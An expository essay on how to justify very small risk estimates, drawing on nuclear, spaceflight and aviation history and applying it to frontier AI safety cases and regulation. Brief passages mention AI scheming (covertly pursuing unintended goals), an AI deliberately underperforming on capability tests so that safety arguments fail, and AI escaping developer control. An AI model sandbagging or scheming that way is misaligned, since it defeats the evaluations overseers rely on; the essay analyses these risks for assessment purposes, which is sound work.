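Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an assessor can claim without any estimate of the risk if the analysis is wrong. Suppose an expert says only that they have confidence 1 − *x* that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most *y*. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement is that the probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

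(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

The result can never be smaller than the doubt, *x*, however small *y* is. If the total is to be no more than one in 100,000 and *y* is one in 200,000, *x* can be at most about one in 200,000 too. The expert therefore needs 99.9995% confidence that the true figure is no more than one in 200,000. By the rule of three, showing from experience that experts are wrong so rarely would take about 600,000 such claims, all of them correct.

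The bound assumes that the system will fail every time if the safety claim is wrong, which hardly anyone believes of a carefully designed system. Bishop and colleagues agree that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces certain failure with the highest probability of failure the assessor finds credible. For example, if the assessor has 99% confidence in a claim of one in a billion, and thinks the probability is at most one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the bound is about one in 100,000.

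The table shows how much confidence in one in 200,000 an assessor needs in order to claim one in 100,000.

| Highest credible risk if the claim is wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Certain failure | 99.9995% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

The last two rows look achievable, but the assessor has to justify the figure in the first column too. Strigini calls this a "backup claim". In his airliner example, one new model in ten is bad, and the first-flight risk is about one in 1,000. That risk would fall to about one in 100,000 if the designers could show that even a bad model's accident rate was at most one in 10,000. If they were only 99% sure of this, and the rate would otherwise still be one in 100, the risk would be about one in 50,000.

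A record of safe operation also relaxes the bound. By the 2011 method, an expert who starts out 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 200,000 can claim one in 100,000 after about 740 failure-free demands, even with no backup claim. The rule of three needs 300,000 trials because it relies on the record alone. In the 2011 method, the record only has to rule out that the system is far worse than the expert thinks. The rest of the support comes from the expert's 99% confidence, which someone still has to justify. If the claim is about risk per year, the record would have to cover about 740 years without a failure.

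These calculations are easy to misuse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no single prior is the worst case for every question. An assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one question to answer another will make the system look safer than the evidence supports.

### Errors in the safe direction

Ord and colleagues also address the objection that errors should cancel out because a flawed analysis may just as easily overstate the risk as understate it. They answer that an estimate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw, and a flaw is equally likely to have made the estimate of one in 100,000 a hundred times too high or a hundred times too low. Correcting an estimate that is too high lowers it by less than 1 in 100,000, while correcting one that is too low raises it by 99 in 100,000. Averaged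 over all the possibilities, including the 90% chance of no flaw, the risk is about 5.9 in 100,000.

The objection is stronger when the analysts have chosen cautious values at every step. Their figure is then an upper limit, and the best estimate could be far below it. But cautious values don't help if the analysts have left out a path or misunderstood how the system works.

Critics have also objected that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. So in practice, *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) should reflect whatever else people know about the activity. A company whose model might help criminals can't give the same reply, because it already knows of a way for the harm to happen.

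They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose a report gives a probability of one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the weighted average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Two arguments, or the same one twice

A second argument for the same conclusion can make a serious error in the first much less likely to matter. For example, the Large Hadron Collider's safety report gave three arguments against worrying about black holes, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. According to several physical theories, any black holes that formed would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, the ones produced by cosmic rays would already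 have done harm. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or the ones produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Suppose a company has two arguments that the risk is one in 100,000, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, and the risk is one in 100 only if both are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000, and the total risk is about 1.1 in 100,000. If the second argument has a 10% chance of a flaw when the first is flawed, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If the only possible flaw is an assumption that both arguments share, the total is about 11 in 100,000, the same as with one argument.

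Analysts can't simply assume that two arguments are independent. In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (translated in 2019), the nineteenth-century mathematician Cournot considered two people who each get one calculation in 20 wrong. If one checks the other's work and agrees with it, he wrote, the chance of error depends on the kind of calculation and the number of digits, and isn't necessarily one in 400. Two people who make random mistakes will rarely write down the same wrong ten-digit number, so their agreement may be better evidence than one in 400 suggests. But if both copied a figure from the same misprinted table, their agreement is very weak evidence that the result is right.

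Two AI safety arguments that look different may depend on the same capability tests, threat model or experts. If they share capability tests and the AI deliberately performed badly on them, both arguments would fail.

The British regulators of the Sizewell B nuclear plant dealt with doubt by accepting a lower reliability requirement for one component. In the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that the evidence for the plant's protection software supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor, and the evidence for that system was stronger. Testing after the plant was licensed supported the figure of one in 1,000 for the software with high confidence.

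### What reviewers can and can't rule out

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to show that the danger is real while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they give no data on how much review helps.

A review that finds no flaws is stronger evidence if reviewers usually catch them. Suppose an analysis starts with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and each review would catch 80% of such flaws. After one clean review the chance is 2.2%, and after four independent ones it is about 0.02%. But if every reviewer would miss the same 5% of flaws because the reviewers share the same assumptions, the chance never falls below about 0.55%. If the risk is one in 100 when the analysis is flawed, this remaining chance of a flaw adds 5.5 in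 100,000 to the total risk.

Recent evidence suggests that outsiders can find problems in AI developers' arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

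One premise was that severe harm would require the stealth of a top human. The reviewers disputed this, noting that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone hiding anything. Their other main example was a trading error that lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, which is less than half of their own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses. They also found that the published case didn't define severe harm or show that it was rigorous enough for the danger.

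These findings weaken the argument, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. We also can't estimate from a single review how often such arguments fail.

### Seven claims at 99.3%

In an early outline of an AI safety case, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*) gave the example of a limit of one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They wanted developers to explain their confidence in each claim. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the risk at half that limit, but the risk is one in 100 a year if the analysis is wrong. To meet the limit, the developer would need 99.9995% confidence in the analysis.

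Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated how confident one must be in the supporting claims to have high confidence in a main claim (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025). Their example is a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which the developer claims it could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the system is offline within one more day. Four further claims about the quality of the evidence and the reasoning bring the total to seven.

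If all seven must be true and they are independent, the confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, that product was only about 17%. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. The doubts added up to 150%, which left no confidence in the main claim. Under either method, 95% confidence in the main claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven.

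Even 95% confidence would be far too low to support a claim of one in 100,000. If the risk is one in 100 when the argument fails, a 5% chance of failure adds 50 in 100,000 to the total risk. By the earlier table, the developer would need 99.95% confidence in the main claim, or about 99.993% in each of seven supporting claims. A full safety case with 100 claims would need 99.9995% confidence in each.

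Adding up the doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume it. The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances that each is false, however the claims depend on each other. Dependence can even help. If the same understaffed team is responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown, the three claims will tend to fail together, and the chance that all three hold is higher than the product of their separate chances of holding. But when safeguards back each other up, as at the chemical plant, this kind of dependence raises the risk.

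The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness, because splitting a vague claim into ten precise ones adds nine more places for doubt even if it improves the argument. Assurance 2.0, the safety-case method that Barrett and colleagues used, lets assessors correct for this by hand, but that makes the result more subjective. A false claim also doesn't always lead to harm. If staff take six days to revise the safety case instead of five, the argument fails, but the delay probably causes no harm. A developer should therefore estimate the harm that would follow from each failure instead of treating the total doubt as the probability of a disaster.

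Murray and colleagues accept that the problem partly applies to their own scenario models, but they believe that using ranges and Monte Carlo simulation still allows them to make claims with high confidence. These methods help with uncertainty about the inputs, but a simulation can run a wrong model a million times without revealing the error.

An alternative is to list specific reasons for doubt, which safety engineers call defeaters, and resolve them one by one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that a defeater of this kind either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't produce a probability. It does show a reviewer what to investigate. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that authors record why they dismissed each doubt, and warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to give an illusion of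 rigour. For a claim of one in 100,000, the list of defeaters is probably more informative than a confidence score, but the developer still has to judge how likely the list is to be incomplete.

A safety case gives readers little reason to lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw if it was written to confirm what the company had already decided. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of this kind of "paper safety", where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise. They criticise AI safety cases that developers assemble only when a system is ready to deploy.

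AI-written documents may weaken the evidence further. A good safety case used to be a sign that its authors understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this may no longer hold when companies are in a hurry and an AI system can produce a coherent case that nobody fully understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they don't understand. They also want each case to list its simplifications and justify treating each one as close enough to the truth for the decision. They devised tests for the decision-makers but haven't yet tried them on anyone, so nobody knows whether people who pass would be better at spotting a flawed analysis.

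## How small estimates fared in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation

Engineers in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation have worked with very small probabilities for decades. Enough has now happened to compare some of their estimates, including one of exactly one in 100,000, with actual events.

### NASA's one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers had put the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at one in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch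 a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The managers' confidence rested partly on the fact that the Shuttle carried people. In a 1985 document on the risk of launching plutonium power supplies, NASA argued that for this reason the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether that meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA also explained that it used numerical probabilities for uncrewed rockets and "engineering judgment" for crewed ones. That hardly explains the managers' figure, since the engineers themselves put the risk of failure about a thousand times higher.

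Louis Ullian, a safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that careful inspection might bring the rate below one in 100, but not to one in 1,000. The Shuttle had two of these boosters, which doubled the risk.

Estimates for the three main engines varied even more. The manufacturer's engineers said one in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said one in 300, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100. Management again said one in 100,000. Feynman worked from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Allowing for that improvement, he guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds.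 A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, which gives one in 500 per engine per mission.

We still don't know who was right about the engines. They never caused the loss of a Shuttle, but 135 flights without such a loss only support an upper bound of about one in 45 on the risk per flight. Even if the true risk had been one in 100 per flight, there would have been a 26% chance of completing the programme without losing a Shuttle to engine failure.

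A clearer warning came from the O-rings, which gas had eroded on earlier flights to a depth of a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were never designed to erode at all. He compared them to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, which has no safety factor even though it is still standing. The erosion was a precursor, an incident that completes part of a scenario without reaching the final harm, but NASA had treated it as evidence of safety. All 24 flights before the Challenger accident had returned, but by the rule of three that record ruled out only risks above about one in eight per flight.

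### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about one in every 68 flights. Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing. If the risk was constant, the 95% confidence interval for the risk per flight runs from about one in 550 to one in 19, and the engineers' estimate of one in 100 is well within it. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

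NASA eventually turned to probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that lists scenarios, gives each a frequency and a consequence, and adds them up. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) collected the results in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. One early analysis predicted a loss in every 35 flights, while another put the risk between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Two limited-scope assessments gave one in 131 and one in 234, and a full assessment gave between one in 161 and one in 90.

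Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, then used the full model and 30 years of experience to estimate what the risk had been throughout the program. Benjamin and colleagues give her result for the first flight as one in 12. The spaceflight news site collectSPACE reported slightly higher figures, one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. At the rates collectSPACE reported, there was only a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all return. NASA may have been lucky, or the estimates may be too high because analysts who know which parts failed may overrate how likely those parts were to fail.

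To see how well a good analysis would have done at the time, Benjamin and colleagues also removed from the model everything NASA had learned from the two accidents. They found that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. If the real risk was about one in ten, the assessment would have given about one in 50. That is a serious error, but the managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000.

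To act on the analysis, NASA would also have had to break its habit of accepting old problems. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Most of the improvement came after fatal accidents. The risk fell by about 40% after the Challenger redesign, but later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began hitting the orbiter. It fell by about 35% after the Columbia accident.

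### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators tried to calculate the chance of a catastrophe long before they had a method they trusted. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a contractor's estimate from the 1960s that put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion a year. At the lower figure, the average wait for an accident would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The regulator didn't believe the estimate, and put much of the error down to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several parts fail.

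In 1972 the regulator recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to try again. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years, 70 person-years of work by 60 people, and about $4 million. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants with event trees and fault trees, which the section on building scenarios explains. The study estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American reactors of this type had run for only some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone supported an upper bound of about one in 67, so the much lower estimate depended on the team's analysis.

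With 100 plants running, the executive summary put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. This estimate included only deaths soon after the accident. The summary also gave a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year of an accident causing 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. For 100 reactors, that is a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of several thousand cancers, so the comparison with meteorites depended heavily on excluding those cancers.

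The team estimated that its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way. It accepted that nobody could prove that the list of accidents was complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed any that would change the overall risk much.

After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the method and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, though they couldn't say by how much.

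The seven reviewers gave reasons why the study might have put the risk too low and reasons why it might have put it too high. It had dealt poorly with common causes, and they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added almost nothing to the risk. But it also gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and it took many cautious values from regulations. Some of the statistics were wrong, and the report was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check a calculation from start to finish. One of the reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

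*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the nuclear industry's consultants at Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. But it found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so even the study's defenders agreed with Lewis that it understated its uncertainty.

### Three Mile Island

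In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and accepted that the original peer review had been inadequate. Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

The accident began when pumps failed and a relief valve opened to release pressure, then stuck open. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped while the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that the reactor needed. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

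Bartel credits the Reactor Safety Study with recognising how dangerous small leaks of coolant could be, at a time when most safety work concerned the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect this finding. The study also predicted that the containment would hold in such an accident, but it didn't include operators misreading the plant's condition and turning off the pumps. Bartel adds that the study can't be compared directly with the accident, because it analysed a reactor from another manufacturer with different steam generators.

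That reasonably explains why the study missed the exact sequence, but it is also a reason to doubt the study's main figure, which was supposed to cover about 100 plants but was based on an analysis of two.

### Counting core melts

Benjamin and colleagues compared the study's estimate of one in 20,000 with the world's record. By their count, commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents that melted a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate. Counting the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately would raise the rate, and other choices also change it.

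| What the analyst counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted reactors | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents in the early years | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents of a kind the analysts had modelled | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

Some wider counts, which include less severe core damage, reach eight events, or about one in 1,900. The choice of what to count can determine whether the study passes the test. Its error margin of a factor of five allowed for a rate as high as one in 4,000, which covers the rate based on three accidents but not the rate based on five reactors.

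The last row of the table, which appears to favour the study, leaves out Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because the analysts hadn't modelled what went wrong there. Someone who wants to know whether a reactor will melt down needs a total that includes the mistakes nobody foresaw. The row is more useful as a measure of how well the analysts handled the risks they knew about, although it is based on a single accident.

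The record can't settle whether the estimate was right. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, the chance of at least three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4%. Stopping the count soon after Fukushima also makes the rate look worse. Reactors have since run for roughly another 5,000 reactor-years, and if none of those included another core melt, the rate is about one in 6,700. The study covered American water-cooled reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. The United States had one core melt in roughly 4,000 reactor-years up to the mid-2010s, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 700 to one in 160,000.

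An estimate of one in 100,000 is much harder to reconcile with the record. If every reactor in the world had been that safe, the chance of three accidents would have been about one in 2,000. The fleet as a whole was not that safe, though some modern plants may well be.

### What the regulators built

Work on risk assessment continued after the dispute. Following the Lewis review and Three Mile Island, the NRC paid for research on the gaps the reviewers had identified, including earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1986 it also adopted safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, with a similar limit for cancer. Those outcomes are too rare to track, so in practice the NRC mostly uses a limit on core damage of about one in 10,000 per reactor-year. That limit is ten times as high as one in 100,000, and it applies to an event that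 may harm nobody outside the plant.

Plants also had to report incidents, which gave analysts far more data than a count of meltdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes the first results of the NRC's precursor programme, published in 1982. Analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. For each event, they estimated the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. The estimate was highest for Three Mile Island, at 100%, and second highest for the Browns Ferry fire.

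Adding up these chances gives a rough estimate of how often core damage occurs. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce ten precursors, each with a 1% chance of leading to core damage. The expected number of core-damage accidents is then 0.1, or one per 10,000 reactor-years, even if none has occurred. The estimate still depends on a model of the steps that didn't happen, and it misses accidents that give no warning. But if a plant's claimed frequency is one in 100,000 reactor-years and it keeps having precursors, outsiders can challenge that claim within a few years.

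Peer review also became more serious. The Reactor Safety Study's successor covered five plants and used more than 15 years of new data. The NRC published a second draft in 1989, and two groups reviewed it, one for the NRC and one for the American Nuclear Society. According to Bartel, the results were similar to the original ones but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. The NRC later ran a pilot at five plants, partly to test whether peer review catches weaknesses in risk assessments.

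Perhaps the most important change was that decisions depended less on the total. In 1995 the NRC decided to use risk assessment alongside its older approach, which requires plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents and to have several layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the results are never the sole basis for a decision. This makes an error in the total less dangerous, since a plant can't remove its emergency cooling solely because an analyst has calculated that it won't need it.

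The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that plants' assessments considered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel stored in nearby pools. The NRC's advisory committee replied that ignoring the method's benefits would be "a disservice to the nation", but conceded that the critics had to work from summaries because the full assessments weren't public. Japan went further after Fukushima. Its regulator now requires operators to carry out a risk assessment every five years and disclose it, as Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues explain.

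### One in a billion per flight hour

Airliners have the best safety record of the three technologies and the smallest official failure probability. Under American and European certification rules, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. This figure applies separately to each system failure of that kind, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the overall chance of a crash.

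European guidance explains how regulators arrived at a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each serious system failure. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident per ten million hours from all system failures together. They then arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this severity and gave each an equal share of that limit.

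No manufacturer can show this through flight testing alone, because it would take about three billion hours without the failure (see the section on event-free records). Engineers use design analysis instead. If two independent units can each do a job, and each fails once in 50,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 2.5 billion. Parts fail often enough for their makers to measure rates like one in 50,000. Engineers then have to show that a fire, a burst tyre or the failure of a shared power supply can't disable both units at once. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low its estimated probability.

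The number leaves out some causes of plane crashes. Regulators require a strict development process for software rather than a failure probability, because they accept that nobody can calculate a credible one. They don't usually ask for the probability of a pilot's mistake either. If the manufacturer can persuade the regulator that a trained crew would deal with a failure, the crew counts as a working safeguard in the analysis.

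Service history provides a check after certification. If a type of airliner flies 30 million hours without a certain failure, that supports an upper bound of only one in ten million per hour, a hundred times the limit. But if the true rate were one in a million per hour, airlines would probably have seen the failure about 30 times.

### The pilots' response in the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

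The failure wasn't extraordinary, and Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the safety assessment in 2019 and found that Boeing had classified such an activation as "major" in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure is allowed to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. The classification depended on pilots recognising and correcting the problem.

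Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the tail surface that MCAS controlled. It did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement in a real plane. That fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots in the accidents had to deal with several apparent emergencies at once. The safety board concluded that they had not responded as Boeing assumed they would.

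A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee criticised both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for how they handled what they knew.

The estimated crash rate depends heavily on this one assumption. Suppose the sensor fault happens once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots always cope, it causes no crashes. If one crew in 100 fails to cope, the crash rate is one in ten million per hour. That is a hundred times the limit for a single failure and as much as the regulators had allowed for all system failures together. If half fail, the rate is one in 200,000 per hour. More accurate data about the sensor would have made almost no difference.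 The sensor fault was also a common cause, because it both triggered MCAS and made the pilots, who were the safeguard, less likely to respond well.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This was far closer to the truth than the original analysis, but the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after the second crash. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly.

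### Unknowable in advance, or useful anyway

In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that nobody can establish such extreme reliability before a technology enters service. He says that testing is too limited and that the analysis depends on judgements nobody can verify to the required precision. Downer accepts that modern airliners are extremely reliable, but he thinks this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly and have learned from a long series of crashes, and that people wrongly credit it to the calculations. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and society wouldn't tolerate as many accidents to learn from.

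Downer's earlier paper, *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), examines how experts protect the credibility of risk assessment after a disaster. They may say that the assessment didn't really fail, that its failure has no bearing on other plants, that people broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem. Any of these may be true, but if experts can always find such an explanation, no accident will ever count against the method. Removing the unmodelled accidents from the core-melt record, as in the table above, has the same effect.

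Siu and colleagues recall that, after Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments gave much smaller probabilities than the accident record implied, and that they hadn't predicted the accident. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought the first complaint relied on an oversimplified use of statistics and the second on a misunderstanding of what the models are for. Looking back after 40 years, Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, said the Reactor Safety Study had captured all the important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He attributed most of its mistakes to a lack of data and experiments.

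Practitioners can cite good examples of risk analysis being useful. Besides small leaks, the Reactor Safety Study identified the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power. The NRC issued a rule about this in 1988, and the loss of power after the tsunami led to the meltdowns at Fukushima. The study also showed that some regulations were stricter than necessary while others were inadequate. In spaceflight, IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* lists greater use of risk assessment during design among the accident's lessons. An analysis can show which safeguard to improve first even if its total is ten times too low, as long as the errors don't change how the safeguards rank.

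These successes don't justify a claim of one in 100,000. Budnitz's "more or less right" would allow an error of several times. That matters little when engineers are choosing between two valves, but it could decide whether a plant meets its limit. *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2024) still lists the difficulty of predicting the accidents that have occurred among its reasons for reexamining the method, so the argument hasn't ended. Downer is right about how much anyone could know in advance, but people can still use the analysis without believing its total, as the practitioners argue.

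### Where the estimates improved

Rocket launches show most directly how much a stable design helps. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of several rockets with the failure rates expected from known risks alone. The early rate was about ten times the rate from known risks for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which was developed in great haste, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two rates were roughly equal for Delta, because its designers had started from Thor, an older rocket that had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

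Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* explains why assessments of new rockets tend to be too optimistic. The models usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have removed many of its early faults. An analyst should therefore raise the estimated failure probability for a new design. Judging by the Shuttle, Atlas and nuclear figures, a factor of three to ten would be reasonable, and a more novel design might need more.

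Even a familiar design needs enough use for its faults to appear. A fault that affects one flight in a million would probably never have shown up in the Shuttle's 135 flights, but it can show up within months in a large fleet of airliners. Pooling experience from many machines works only if the machines are similar and someone passes the lessons on. Airlines around the world fly the same few types, so a repair for one plane usually applies to thousands. The world's reactors differ much more, and 15,000 reactor-years is a short record for events as rare as core melts.

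Compulsory reporting adds failures that did not become disasters to the record, but people still have to act on the reports. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling too early. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the manufacturer recognised the danger and urged clearer instructions for operators, but these had not reached Three Mile Island 18 months later, when a relief valve stuck open there and the operators made the same mistake.

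## What AI developers and regulators would have to produce

Nuclear regulators needed decades of compulsory reports, agreed definitions and published analyses before anyone could test their estimates of very small probabilities. At the end of 2026, AI developers face a growing number of laws and policies on catastrophic risk, but these produce little of the evidence needed to support a claim of one in 100,000.

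### Harm in numbers, likelihood in words

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a scenario analysis. It explicitly calls for risk modelling (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary set of rules called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2026 it was also circulating a draft federal bill, according to a CNA article based on a Politico report.

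| Text | Scenarios | Likelihood | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers write them for each major risk | Developers estimate it, in numbers or in words | The developer, using levels of capability |
| California's SB 53 | The law lists kinds of catastrophe | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer, using its own thresholds |
| Anthropic's policy | Each risk report describes "threat models" | Not "significantly more likely" | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
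| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control | "Foreseeable, imminent" | A federal judge |

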